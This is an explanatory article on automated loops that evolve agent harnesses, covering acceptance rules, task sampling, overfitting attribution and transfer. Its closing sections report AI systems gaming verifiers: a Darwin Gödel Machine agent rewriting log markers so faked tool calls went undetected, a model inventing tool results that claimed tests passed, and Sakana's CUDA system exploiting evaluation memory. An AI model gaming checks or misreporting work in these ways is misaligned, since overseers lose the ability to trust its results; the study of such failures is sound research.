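- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the selection set and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
- The Bayes gate uses an earlier pilot run to estimate how good proposals usually are, and accepts a candidate only if its true gain is probably positive on average.

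The Bayes gate rests on the quantities in the winner's-curse formula. If proposals have an average true gain μ, and errors are independent, the best estimate of a candidate's true gain is μ + h² × (measured gain − μ). This is above zero only if the measured gain exceeds

−μ · e² / s².

Suppose the average proposal lowers the true score by 5 points, true gains have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the measured gain has a standard error of 5.6 points, as it could with 16 tasks. A change is then worth accepting only if its measured gain is above about 10 points. With 256 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.4 points and the threshold to 0.6. Greedy acceptance, which accepts any measured gain above zero, is the best rule only if proposals neither help nor harm on average.

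The table gives the average gain in held-out accuracy over eight runs, in percentage points, with 16 and then 64 selection tasks.

| Rule | 1.5B, TREC | 7B, TREC | 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.5B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 / 18.5 | 14.0 / 19.8 | −0.6 / 0.0 | 1.5 / −1.1 |
| McNemar | 6.3 / 14.6 | 1.8 / 13.6 | 0.0 / −0.2 | 0.0 / 2.7 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 / 17.7 | 7.6 / 15.9 | −2.3 / −1.1 | 1.1 / 1.9 |
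| Bayes gate | 12.4 / 20.2 | 11.5 / 15.8 | 0.5 / −1.7 | −4.3 / −1.9 |

No stricter rule reliably beat greedy acceptance. With 16 tasks, the Bayes gate ended 2.1 points lower than greedy acceptance on average (95 percent interval −4.3 to 0.1), and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower, which could be chance. The McNemar rule missed most of the available gain on TREC. With 16 tasks, it accepted only 3 changes in 32 runs, none harmful on the held-out tasks. Greedy acceptance accepted 69, of which 19 were harmful, but still ended with better instructions on TREC because many of the others were large improvements.

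These whole runs did not include PACE. With 16 tasks, it would hardly ever accept a change, because it requires at least eight more wins than losses. In exploratory runs, Hu and Tang tried a related betting rule that adjusts the size of its bets. That rule accepted nothing with 16 tasks. With 64 tasks on TREC, it ended 1.8 to 9.5 points below greedy acceptance, though there were only three runs per setting.

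### How both results can be true

The stricter rules helped when Hu and Tang tested single decisions, each on fresh tasks. With 16 tasks, the average greedy decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points, while the Bayes gate raised it by 0.28 and PACE by 0.02. The gate helped mainly by accepting changes in only 8 percent of decisions, compared with 44 percent for the greedy rule. About 59 percent of the changes it accepted were harmful, almost the same share as for the greedy rule.

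Unlike single decisions, whole runs reuse their tasks, so lock-in may make greedy acceptance stricter as a run goes on. Adding a strict test would then help less. Hu and Tang consider this consistent with their results but did not test it directly. Their loops scored each instruction only once per task and stored the result, so an incumbent with a lucky score kept it. ZayxShawn's experiment used random sampling, so a new attempt at a task could give a different answer. If its greedy loop retested the incumbent each round, lock-in would have been weaker, which might explain why the loop kept making changes.

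The number of real improvements available also differed. ZayxShawn's loops had either one enormous improvement to find or none worth having, so a strict rule was unlikely to reject a worthwhile change. On TREC, most first rewrites were real improvements, and a rule that rejected them missed much of the available gain.

Finally, the two studies emphasise different outcomes, with ZayxShawn counting false changes and Hu and Tang measuring the result at the end of the run. A false change matters more if somebody has to maintain the extra code or if a fault could hurt users. A strict rule is better suited to a mature harness, where most proposals do harm, than to a bare one with many easy improvements left. In either case, the available evidence limits how well the rule works. On TREC, greedy acceptance with 64 tasks gained more than any of the rules did with 16.

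### Getting more from each test run

Because evidence is the limiting factor, how a loop allocates its test runs matters. Staged evaluation starts with a quick test, as Fishtest does with short games and the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its first ten tasks. This works well for removing broken candidates, but a very small first stage can't identify modest gains. The GEPA runs in Hu and Tang's study used first batches of three tasks. In the running example, a candidate with a true gain of 4 points would beat the incumbent on such a batch about 24 percent of the time, compared with about 19 percent for a candidate with no gain.

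Another approach is to choose tasks on which the versions are likely to differ. *Task-CoEvolve* (Miyai, Aizawa and Yamasaki, 2026) added this to Meta-Harness, which normally runs every candidate harness on the whole selection set. By the end of one search on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the candidates had never solved 21 tasks and had solved 43 others more than two-thirds of the time. Running those tasks again reveals little about which harness is better.

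Task-CoEvolve draws a new subset for each round, and a task's chance of selection rises with its weight,

max(p(1 − p), ℓ) + λ/√n,

where p is the share of past attempts that passed and n is the number of attempts. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a task that half the attempts passed, 0.09 at 90 percent and zero at 100 percent. The small constant ℓ applies only to tasks that nobody has solved yet, since a better harness might solve them. The last term, scaled by the constant λ, favours tasks with few attempts.

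The raw pass rate on such a subset would be misleading because task difficulty varies from round to round. On Terminal-Bench, Miyai and colleagues start from the average past pass rate over all N tasks and adjust it for the difference between the candidate's results and past pass rates. Each sampled task adds (x − p) / (πN), where x is the candidate's result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), p is the task's past pass rate, and π is its chance of being in the subset. If a task has a past pass rate of 50 percent and a 40 percent chance of selection, a pass raises the estimate by 1.4 points and a fail lowers it by the same amount. A pass on a task that every past attempt passed leaves the estimate unchanged.

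They compared this with testing each candidate on all 89 tasks, with 10 candidates per search. The other three methods tested each candidate on 18 tasks. The pass rates are for the chosen harness on all 89 tasks.

| Tasks used for each candidate | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| All 89 | 62.9% | 42.7% |
| 18, chosen by Task-CoEvolve | 61.8% | 41.6% |
| 18, drawn at random each round | 59.6% | 37.1% |
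| The same 18 every round | 55.1% | 39.3% |

Task-CoEvolve came within one task of the full search with both models. It used 80 percent fewer input tokens with GPT-5.6 Luna and 67 percent fewer with Qwen. Search time fell by only about half, because running the longest tasks and writing new candidates took as long as before.

The comparison with random subsets is less clear. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the random method was only two tasks worse, and it cost $8 instead of $30 because informative tasks tend to be long. For $30, it could have tested several times as many tasks. Each result also comes from one search with one attempt per task, so differences of a few tasks could be noise. A text classification experiment with three runs per method and separate held-out tasks also favored Task-CoEvolve, but only slightly. Using a fifth of the selection tasks, Task-CoEvolve reached 49.3 percent and random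 subsets reached 48.2, while the full search reached 48.6.

The estimates were also only moderately good at ranking candidates. In the text classification search that used a fifth of the tasks, the candidate with the highest estimate actually ranked 12th of 60. Task-CoEvolve fixes the number of tasks per candidate in advance, so it can't drop a clearly bad candidate early or run more tasks when a decision is close, as a sequential test would. Miyai and colleagues leave combining the two methods to future work.

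## Do the gains carry over to new tasks?

A careful acceptance rule can show that a score rose for a reason other than luck, but not what that reason was. The new harness may contain something that helps only on these tests, such as an answer to one of the tasks or a rule that fits the benchmark's style of question. It may use more computing per task, for instance by making several attempts and choosing the best. Or it may have a better design, such as a tool that shows the model the right part of a file. A better design is the most likely of these to help on new tasks. Extra computing may help too, but a developer can add it without searching for a new harness.

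### Splitting a gain into three parts

Ding and colleagues developed Harness-Delta Attribution to estimate how much each of these contributes. It compares the starting harness with the final one on the search set, and stops if a significance test can't tell them apart. Otherwise, an analysis agent builds two more harnesses, and a person reviews its decisions:

- The scaled harness is the starting harness with as much computing per task as the final one uses. If the final harness calls the model ten times as often, the scaled one might run each task ten times and take the majority answer.
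- The neutralized harness is the final harness with its detected shortcuts disabled and everything else left alone. Shortcuts include constant answers, lookup tables, rules that match particular wording, and thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics.

If S is a harness's score, the three parts of the gain are

overfitting = S(final) − S(neutralized),

extra computing = S(scaled) − S(starting),

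remainder = S(neutralized) − S(scaled).

Suppose the starting harness scores 50 percent and the final one scores 80. The starting harness scores 56 when given the final one's computing budget, and the final harness scores 65 without its shortcuts. Of the 30 points gained, 6 come from extra computing, 15 come from overfitting, and the other 9 come from neither.

The analysis can miss a shortcut, or find one that it can't remove without breaking useful code. Ding and colleagues therefore treat their figure for overfitting as a lower bound on overfitting, and the remainder as an upper bound on real improvement. They also define "overfitting" more broadly than usual, to include any pattern specific to the benchmark, even one that raises the score on held-out tasks from the same benchmark.

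They analysed 25 combinations of model, benchmark and search method. The methods were Meta-Harness, Agentic Harness Engineering and SkillOpt, which edits a written guide for the agent but not its code. In the 21 cases with a significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54 percent of the gain on average and extra computing for 14 percent. The benchmarks differed greatly, as the averages for each one show:

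| Benchmark | Cases | Overfitting | Extra computing | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (listing creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath accounted for 13 of the 21 cases and nearly all the overfitting. Different benchmarks could have made the 54 percent much higher or lower, so it is not a general rate for such loops.

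CREATE rewards long lists of valid and varied answers, and the search methods that could edit the control code changed it to request more answers. One harness from Meta-Harness made 20 calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 per question. Giving the starting harness the same amount of compute produced about half of the evolved harness's gain. For another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the starting harness with extra compute did better than the evolved one.

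### A harness that never calls the model

In ALFWorld, an agent moves through a house described in text and carries out tasks such as heating a tomato and putting it on a table. Ding and colleagues ran Meta-Harness on 50 of these games, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the proposer and the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B as the player. The harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503, and its success rate rose from 0 to 100 percent. The final version never called the model. It chose every action using a table of where 47 kinds of object are usually found and a fixed recipe for each type of task.

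The same program won 93.3 percent of 120 held-out games, which included a room and three types of task that were missing from the search games. Although this score would ordinarily indicate excellent transfer, Ding and colleagues consider the program overfitted because it relies on the simulator's fixed vocabulary and could fail after a small change in wording. They suspect that the proposer had already been exposed to the benchmark in training, which would explain why the code includes steps for cooling objects even though none of the search games required them.

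If a program wins most ALFWorld games without using the model, its score is not evidence that the agent became better at planning. The program might still suit someone who only needs to win those games, and it costs almost nothing to run.

LiveMath has a simpler flaw. Of the 35 search questions, 21 included the option that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and this option was right every time. All three search methods found the pattern. Meta-Harness wrote code that selects the option whenever it appears, SkillOpt made it the default answer, and Agentic Harness Engineering added an instruction to choose it.

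The option also appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and it is again always the correct answer. With the harness from Meta-Harness, Qwen3.5-0.8B answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71. Testing on held-out tasks can reveal that a harness has memorised particular questions, but not that it exploits a habit the question writers followed in both sets.

### What remained on SWE-bench

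SWE-bench Verified gave the best evidence of better design. The largest gain there, 33.3 points for the model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, came mostly from a check that detects when the harness fails to read the model's command. Such failures can happen on any task, and 94 percent of the gain remained after the analysis.

The harness for a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, warned the model when an edit had changed nothing, which is generally useful. It also warned that a patch was too large once the patch added 12 lines or deleted 8, because successful patches in the search set were short. Disabling this second rule alone removed 23 percent of the gain, but the rule could do harm on a project where correct repairs are longer.

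Two of the five SWE-bench harnesses did worse than their starting versions on held-out tasks, even though the analysis had assigned their entire gain to the remainder. Those gains were only four and six tasks out of 48 (8.3 and 12.5 points), so luck is a likely explanation. By the exact McNemar test, a net gain of four tasks would not be significant at the 5 percent level even if the harness still solved every task the starting version had solved. The method's own significance test doesn't account for the loop having picked the winner from many candidates. The method also has no separate category for luck, so the remainder can include luck as well as undetected overfitting.

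Outside ALFWorld, the held-out gain was smaller than the search gain in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in 8. In 4 cases, the evolved harness was worse than the original.

### Would repeated attempts do as well?

Searching for a harness takes many test runs, and the same computing could be used for more attempts at the tasks themselves. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these uses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89-task benchmark. One method made five independent attempts at each task with a minimal harness. The other, a version of Agentic Harness Engineering, started with the same harness and attempted each task once in each of five rounds, rewriting the harness between rounds. The table gives average pass rates for three models, in percent.

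| Method | With test results | Without test results |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 67.6 | 68.2 |
| Starting harness, best of five attempts | 82.0 | 72.3 |
| Evolved harness, one attempt | 69.7 | 67.4 |

With test results, the repeated-sampling method submits any attempt that passes, so it solves a task if one of its five attempts does. The evolved harness is scored on only one attempt, which exaggerates the gap between 82.0 and 69.7 percent. When Wang and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any of five attempts passed, harness evolution reached 79.0 percent, which is closer but still no better than repeating the original harness.

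Repeated sampling also needs a way to recognise a correct answer every time someone uses the agent. A programmer with a good test suite has one, but most users don't. When the model had no test results and had to pick the best of its own five attempts, the pass rate still rose by about 4 points. The evolved harness did slightly worse than the original in that setting, but the loop also had no test results to learn from, so this is weak evidence about loops that have them.

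The more direct test of transfer used 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing the harness and 34 held-out tasks for measuring the result. The average pass rate on the held-out tasks was 63.2 percent both before and after the search. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With two runs on 34 tasks, the gain and the loss are each equal to about one attempt in 68.

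This is good evidence against a large gain, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points. The search was also much shorter than a typical Meta-Harness run. Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench may leave little for a harness to improve. A command line and a basic prompt are enough for most tasks that current models can solve, and the remaining failures may come from the models' own limits.

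### Harnesses that helped on new tasks

Meta-Harness has a better record where its developers had enough data to set some aside. Lee and colleagues searched for a harness using three text classification datasets, then tested the one they found on nine others, on subjects such as finance, news and emotions. It averaged 73.1 percent, compared with 70.2 for the best hand-designed harness and 67.0 for a prompt with no examples, and it scored highest on six of the nine datasets. The harness received labelled examples from each new dataset, so its way of using examples carried over, rather than knowledge of particular categories.

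Their mathematics harness looks up solved problems that resemble the current one. It raised scores by an average of 4.7 points across five models. One of these, GPT-OSS-20B, was used to select the harness, but the other four were not used in the search and gained about 5 points. Most of the improvement came from looking up solved problems at all, since an ordinary keyword search over the same collection gained 3.4 points. The evolved design added the remaining 1.3.

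*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had nine models improve a minimal harness that could only run shell commands and submit an answer. The models worked with 160 tasks, and the final harnesses ran on 448 others. GPT-5.6 Sol got the best result, raising the score from 29.7 to 46.3 percent, close to the 47.5 percent of a set of human-built harnesses.

Most of that gain came from questions that required searching the web, where the score rose from 11.7 to 44.5 percent. The starting harness had no web search tools, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote some. The score on office tasks rose by only 3.2 points. Huang and colleagues had also chosen tasks on which better harnesses tended to score higher, so the gain on an ordinary mix of tasks would probably be smaller. Still, the lack of search tools was a real fault, and fixing it helped on new tasks.

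A strong agent is harder to improve because it has fewer failures to repair and more successes to break. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, put this in a formula. If the old harness passes a share p of tasks, and the new one repairs a share r of the failures and breaks a share q of the successes, then

gain = (1 − p)r − pq.

They tested whether the gains carried over using DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks, after searching on 100 tasks from a separate benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The starting agent passed 73.2 percent of DeepSWE. Their reproduction of Meta-Harness had raised the score on the search tasks, but on DeepSWE it fixed about 47 percent of the tasks the starting agent had failed and broke about 23 percent of those it had passed. The fixes added 12.7 percentage points and the breakages removed 16.8, for a net loss of 4.1. At that repair rate, the harness could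 have broken at most 17 percent of the previously passed tasks without lowering the score.

TransHarness, the paper's own method, compares a successful and a failed attempt at the same task, then writes a rule for when to interrupt the agent and what to ask it to check. It discards rules that would interrupt almost every attempt or that depend on the solution to the original task. On DeepSWE, the resulting harness gained 13.0 points and lost 9.7, for a net gain of 3.2 after rounding.

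Much of this movement is probably chance. With 113 tasks and three runs, the standard error of each net change is about 3 points or more, so neither the 4.1-point loss nor the 3.2-point gain is convincing alone. But the new method raised scores by 1.1 to 7.9 points in all 12 combinations of model, harness and benchmark that Xia and colleagues tried. One agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 89.9 to 95.5 percent, although the search had used no tasks from that benchmark. This consistency is fairly strong evidence that some harness changes carry over from one programming benchmark to another.

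### Adapting to one game at a time

Wang and colleagues found much larger gains on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules the player has to discover. Their agent could rewrite its own memory, skills and tools while it played, within a budget of 2,000 actions. The comparison agent had the same starting harness and budget but could only revise its play. The score depends on how much of a game the agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

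The score rose by about 80 percent with both models, from 43.3 to 77.5 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 with GPT-5.6 Terra. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra went from 11.8 to the maximum of 100. The researchers had started from a published harness, VISTA, with its memory updates switched off, and part of the improvement came from switching them back on, which brought the scores to 59.3 and 25.9. The rest came from new skills and from tools the agents wrote for their own use, such as one that lists the differences between two frames of a game.

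The agent developed each harness on one game and earned its score on that same game, so these gains don't show that a harness helps on other games. Nobody tried the harness from one game on another. There is some reason to doubt that it would help, since the hand-built harnesses mentioned earlier did not carry over to new games.

This sort of adaptation can still be valuable when an agent can practise on the job it has to do. Wang and colleagues also tried it on five longer games, including one about running a theme park, with 12 hours for each. With harness changes, the average score was 13 percent higher for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5 percent higher for GPT-5.4. The researchers attribute the contrast with Terminal-Bench to the games' difficulty, unfamiliar rules and detailed feedback during play.

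### New successes or more frequent ones?

An agent's pass rate on new tasks can rise because it solves tasks it could never solve before, or because it succeeds more often on tasks it already solved sometimes. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) call the first expansion and the second elicitation. To tell the two apart, they ran the starting harness and one found by Meta-Harness up to 128 times on every task.

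One benchmark was LawBench, where the model GPT-OSS-20B had to name the criminal charges in a case. On 100 held-out cases, the new harness raised single-attempt accuracy by 25.14 points. Of these, 21.02 came from 49 cases that both harnesses solved at least once in 64 attempts. The new harness solved 7 cases that the old one never solved, and never solved 4 that the old one did. The number of cases solved at least once therefore rose only from 53 to 56.

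For a user who gets one answer per case, this is a large improvement whatever it is called. The difference matters more for a system that learns from its own successes, since a task it never solves gives it nothing to learn from. The count of solved cases is also an imperfect measure, because some successes in 64 attempts will be lucky guesses. The old harness drew a new set of examples for every attempt, and this variety may have helped it solve more cases over many attempts.

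Expansion does happen, especially when the agent can gather information. In one question from HotpotQA, the answer depended on an encyclopedia article about the film producer George Litto. The old harness reused the original question as its second search query and never found the article in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for a name from its first search results, found the article 125 times, and answered correctly 122 times.

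Results on hard tasks were mixed. On the hard HotpotQA questions, the old harness solved 70.7 percent at least once in 128 attempts, and the two new ones solved 70.7 and 73.2 percent. The old harness with a larger model solved 78.0 percent. A further search focused on hard questions made success more frequent, but the share solved at least once was still only 73.2 percent. In AppWorld, the benchmark of simulated apps, the share of hard tasks solved at least once rose from 82.5 percent to between 88.9 and 92.1 percent.

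*HarnessBank* (2026) reports a more positive result. Its harnesses significantly improved performance on held-out tasks in six domains, and the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts rose by 5.5 to 15.4 percent. Three attempts are too few to show that the harnesses expanded the set of solvable tasks, although *HarnessBank* presents the rise as proof that they did. If an agent's chance of solving a task rises from 5 to 40 percent, its chance of at least one success in three attempts rises from 14 to 78 percent, even though it could already solve the task.

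Kim and colleagues also tested their text classification harness on three new datasets. Single-attempt accuracy rose slightly on two of them, but the share of tasks solved over 64 attempts was 6 to 11 percentage points lower than with the old harness on all three. They found one cause in the code. When a dataset has many short labels, the harness uses a prompt that allows several labels in one answer. This suits court cases with several charges, but messages from bank customers need exactly one label. The harness gave two labels to a message from a customer who wanted a new card and mentioned living in the United States, so its answer was wrong. On the same bank dataset, Lee and colleagues' harness scored 82.7 percent, compared with 86.0 percent for a simple prompt with 32 examples.

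### How far the gains reach

"New tasks" can mean anything from another puzzle of the same type to a different kind of work. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied three improvement methods to each of six games, giving 18 pairs of method and game. It then tested the improved agents on new versions of the same game, harder versions, and other games. For games that depend mainly on a different ability, such as planning instead of reasoning, the results cover one method in eight combinations.

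| What the improved agent played | Combinations with a gain |
|---|---|
| New versions, same difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| Harder versions | 14 of 18 |
| Another game, same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| Another game, different main ability | 5 of 8 |

If the changes made no difference, about half the combinations would show a gain by chance. Compared with that rate, gains carried over well to new versions of the same game and fairly well to harder ones, but there was little sign of a general benefit for other games. Agents that were improved on a game called Hero did better on one called Sweepmine with all three methods, but agents that were improved on Sweepmine did worse on Hero.

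*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes a similar decline. After four rounds on three tasks in optimizing computer systems, a harness raised the average score on them by 0.12. The gain was 0.06 on related tasks and 0.03 with a different model, and there was no clear gain on unrelated kinds of task. In *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests research agents on 20 held-out scientific tasks, the overall changes for 24 improved agents ranged from −3.34 to +2.62 percent. Half of the changes were negative, and every agent did worse on at least 8 of the 20 tasks.

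The evidence is mixed on whether a harness's gains carry over to a different model. *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.6 percent on held-out tasks with a harness developed with GPT-5.4, up from 70.2 percent with one that offered only a command line. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a harness developed with Gemini 3 Flash also helped two stronger models. On one benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash with the new harness beat Claude Fable 5 with the old one, by 1,858 points to 1,796. On a second benchmark the gains were smaller, and Claude Fable 5 showed no clear improvement.

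*VERSE* (2026) found that its gains carried over from Python to newer tasks in four other programming languages when the model stayed the same. When the model changed, harnesses tuned to one model mostly stopped helping. The results may conflict because some edits supply a tool that any model can use, while others correct a particular model's habits. For example, a reminder to stop exploring and write an answer doesn't help a model that already does so.

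### RSI Bench: improvements scored on hidden tests

*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a broader test of whether AI agents can make improvements that last. The benchmark, from the company Scale AI, has 45 tasks contributed by about 60 researchers. Each task is a problem in AI development, such as choosing training data, designing a model or making one run faster. The agent starts with a working version and has up to 12 hours on a powerful graphics processor to improve it.

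The agent can run a validation script as often as it likes, so it both proposes changes and decides which to keep. Its submission then moves to a clean environment and runs on a hidden test. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

(submission − baseline) / (best possible − baseline).

In one task, the baseline solves 11 percent of the problems. An agent that reaches 74 percent has gained 63 of the 89 available points, or 71 percent. A submission worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

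GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average of the 13 models, closing 29.7 percent of the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 closed 27.4 percent. The agents never saw the tests used to measure these gains, so the gains can't come from fitting the validation data alone. But Yi and Gosai don't report how much the agents gained on the validation script, so it's unclear how much of the apparent progress disappeared on the hidden tests.

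No model averaged more than 6.2 percent on tasks in pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. The scoring may partly explain this, because a task's best possible score can be zero prediction error, which no model can reach on ordinary text. Even an excellent improvement may therefore close only a small part of the gap to that score.

Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds them, has not yet happened. They also note that the scores are rising quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, closed 24.9 percent of the gap.

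## What happens when a system can pass the tests without doing the task?

Test gaming means passing a test without doing the task, whether by accident or by interfering with the check. Running enough tasks averages out bad luck, and testing on different kinds of tasks usually reveals a change that only helps on the original kind. Neither helps when the verifier is faulty, because a verifier that passes wrong answers will do so on new tasks too.

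Suppose that a version of an agent really solves a share s of its tasks, and that the verifier wrongly passes a share f of its failures. Its measured pass rate is then

s + (1 − s)f.

If the current system solves 60 percent of tasks and the verifier wrongly passes 5 percent of its failures, it scores 62 percent. If a proposed replacement solves only 56 percent but the verifier wrongly passes 25 percent of its failures, it scores 67 percent. An automated loop that selects by score will choose the replacement, and running 10,000 tasks instead of 100 only makes that mistake more certain. Held-out tasks don't help if the same verifier scores them.

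### Patches that passed every test and were still wrong

Software researchers ran into this problem before language models could write useful code. An automated program repair tool starts with a program that fails a test and tries edits until all the tests pass. If a function should return the larger of two numbers and its only test uses 3 and 5, a patch that always returns the second number will pass.

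In program repair, a patch overfits if it passes all the developers' tests but doesn't fix the bug in general. Edward Smith and colleagues showed in 2015 that such patches can fail on tests the repair tool wasn't given. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one estimate that 73 to 81 percent of patches for two collections of C programs overfit, and another that 92 to 98 percent of patches from three repair techniques did.

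*High-Quality Automated Program Repair* (2021) checked the patches from four tools against independent test suites. Only 13.8 to 41.6 percent passed in full, and the patches typically broke more than they repaired. A test can run a line of code without checking that its result is right, and test suites that ran more of the program's code did not lead to better patches. The correlation was negative but extremely small.

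More tests can help, but someone has to know what they should check. *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) added generated tests to the repair process for 224 bugs and found deep limitations. One general difficulty is that every test needs an expected output, and a tool that has only the buggy program can't assume that program's output is correct.

### Wrong tests in current coding benchmarks

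Developers wrote SWE-bench's tests to check one particular patch, not to catch every wrong patch an agent might submit. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches from 30 leading agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184 of them, about 20 percent.

One task asks for a change in how Django passes a password to the PostgreSQL database program. The password has to go into an environment variable, which can only hold text, so the correct patch converts it to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed, but they would fail if a password were stored as a number.

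To find such gaps, Yu and colleagues first add tests for code near the correct patch that no existing test runs. A language model then writes faulty patches that pass all the tests so far, and their system adds tests to reject them. It also loosens tests that require incidental details of the correct patch. Models make many of these judgements, so some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistakes. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems in which an average of 7.8 percent of passing patches were wrong.

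The weak tests also changed which agent looked best. On the new tests, the top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, dropping it to fifth place, while the runner-up's fell from 77.4 to 65.4 percent, moving it to first. If the new tests are right, a loop choosing between these two by the original tests would have kept the worse agent, because those tests passed about 44 percent of its failures and 35 percent of the runner-up's.

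Tests can also reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks, or about 82. That is 16 percent of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound.

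Some of these tests required details that the task never mentioned. One task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails. Another task's tests cover three separate issues, but its description mentions only one. An agent can pass such tests by recalling the missing details. On a Django task whose tests need an unmentioned parameter, `edit_only`, GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from Django's release history.

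A loop can acquire the same knowledge from the verifier's output instead of from training data. If that output includes the message that `get_annotation` could not be imported, a proposer that reads it can write the name into the harness. The score then rises, but the agent is no better at repairing software.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which audits SWE-bench Pro and estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken. Human reviewers found that 9.4 percent of tasks had tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The automated part of the audit found this fault in only 4.1 percent, so it seems easy to miss.

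Terminal-Bench 2.0, which many of the loops described earlier used, had similar problems. Version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, according to its release note (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Nine depended on outside software or data that had since changed, and eight allowed too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task's instructions called for a PostgreSQL database query, but its tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL. An edit telling the agent to ignore the instructions and use Spark SQL could have scored higher than the incumbent.

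These faults mostly lowered every agent's score. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, compared 19 agents on both versions and found gains of up to 12 points but almost the same ranking (a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 means an identical order). The stable ranking is reassuring for comparisons of finished agents, but less so for a loop, which may be choosing between harnesses that differ by one or two tasks and can adapt to each fault it meets. Repairs also take a long time. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a later release, fixed another 19 tasks.

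### The Darwin Gödel Machine and the missing markers

In the cases so far, the verifier was already wrong before it tested the candidate. A candidate can also change the verifier's input, as happened in a side experiment by Zhang, Hu and colleagues with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

The model in that system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes invented tool use when its input became very long. It would write out a command and a made-up report that all of a project's tests had passed, instead of running them. The researchers ran the loop for 150 iterations to find an agent that prevented this. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn up to 2 points for avoiding invented tool use and using real tools throughout.

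Whenever the model really used a tool, the agent's code put special markers in the log. A model that faked a tool call tended to copy these markers, so the checking program looked for them in the model's ordinary text and counted the tool use as faked if it found any.

Agent 96 scored 1.67 by honest means, which included deleting invented tool results from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. The second edit replaced the markers with another format for the same information, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still invent tool use, but the check could no longer detect it.

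Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that the high score did not match the agent's behaviour, and published the edit. They don't describe a repair to the check. They had already hidden the checking program from the proposer, and they report that gaming was more common when the proposer could read it. But the proposer was allowed to edit the code that wrote the markers, so hiding the rest of the check did not prevent gaming.

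### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a loop that writes faster CUDA kernels, small programs that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. It starts from an operation in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and has language models write four new kernels at a time. A kernel counts as correct if its output matches PyTorch's. The loop then times the correct kernels and shows the models up to five of them, sorted from slowest to fastest, as examples for the next round.

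*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported a median speed-up of 1.52 times on the 186 operations, out of 250, where the system's code matched or beat PyTorch, and more than 50 times on a few. Outsiders tried to confirm the speed-ups and could not. Sakana AI admitted that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check (quoted in Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*).

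The statement doesn't explain the exploit further, but Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, from the group that made the benchmark, lists a common one of this kind:

1. The evaluation code runs the PyTorch version, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory.
2. The candidate kernel receives the same block of memory for its own output.
3. The kernel does nothing, so the old answer stays where it is.
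4. The evaluation code compares the two outputs, finds that they match, and records an extremely short running time.

Before the announcement, Sakana had already caught the system reusing PyTorch's results and thrown out the affected results, but catching that exploit evidently didn't make the evaluation code safe. After the outside checks, the company apologised, strengthened the code and promised a revised paper.

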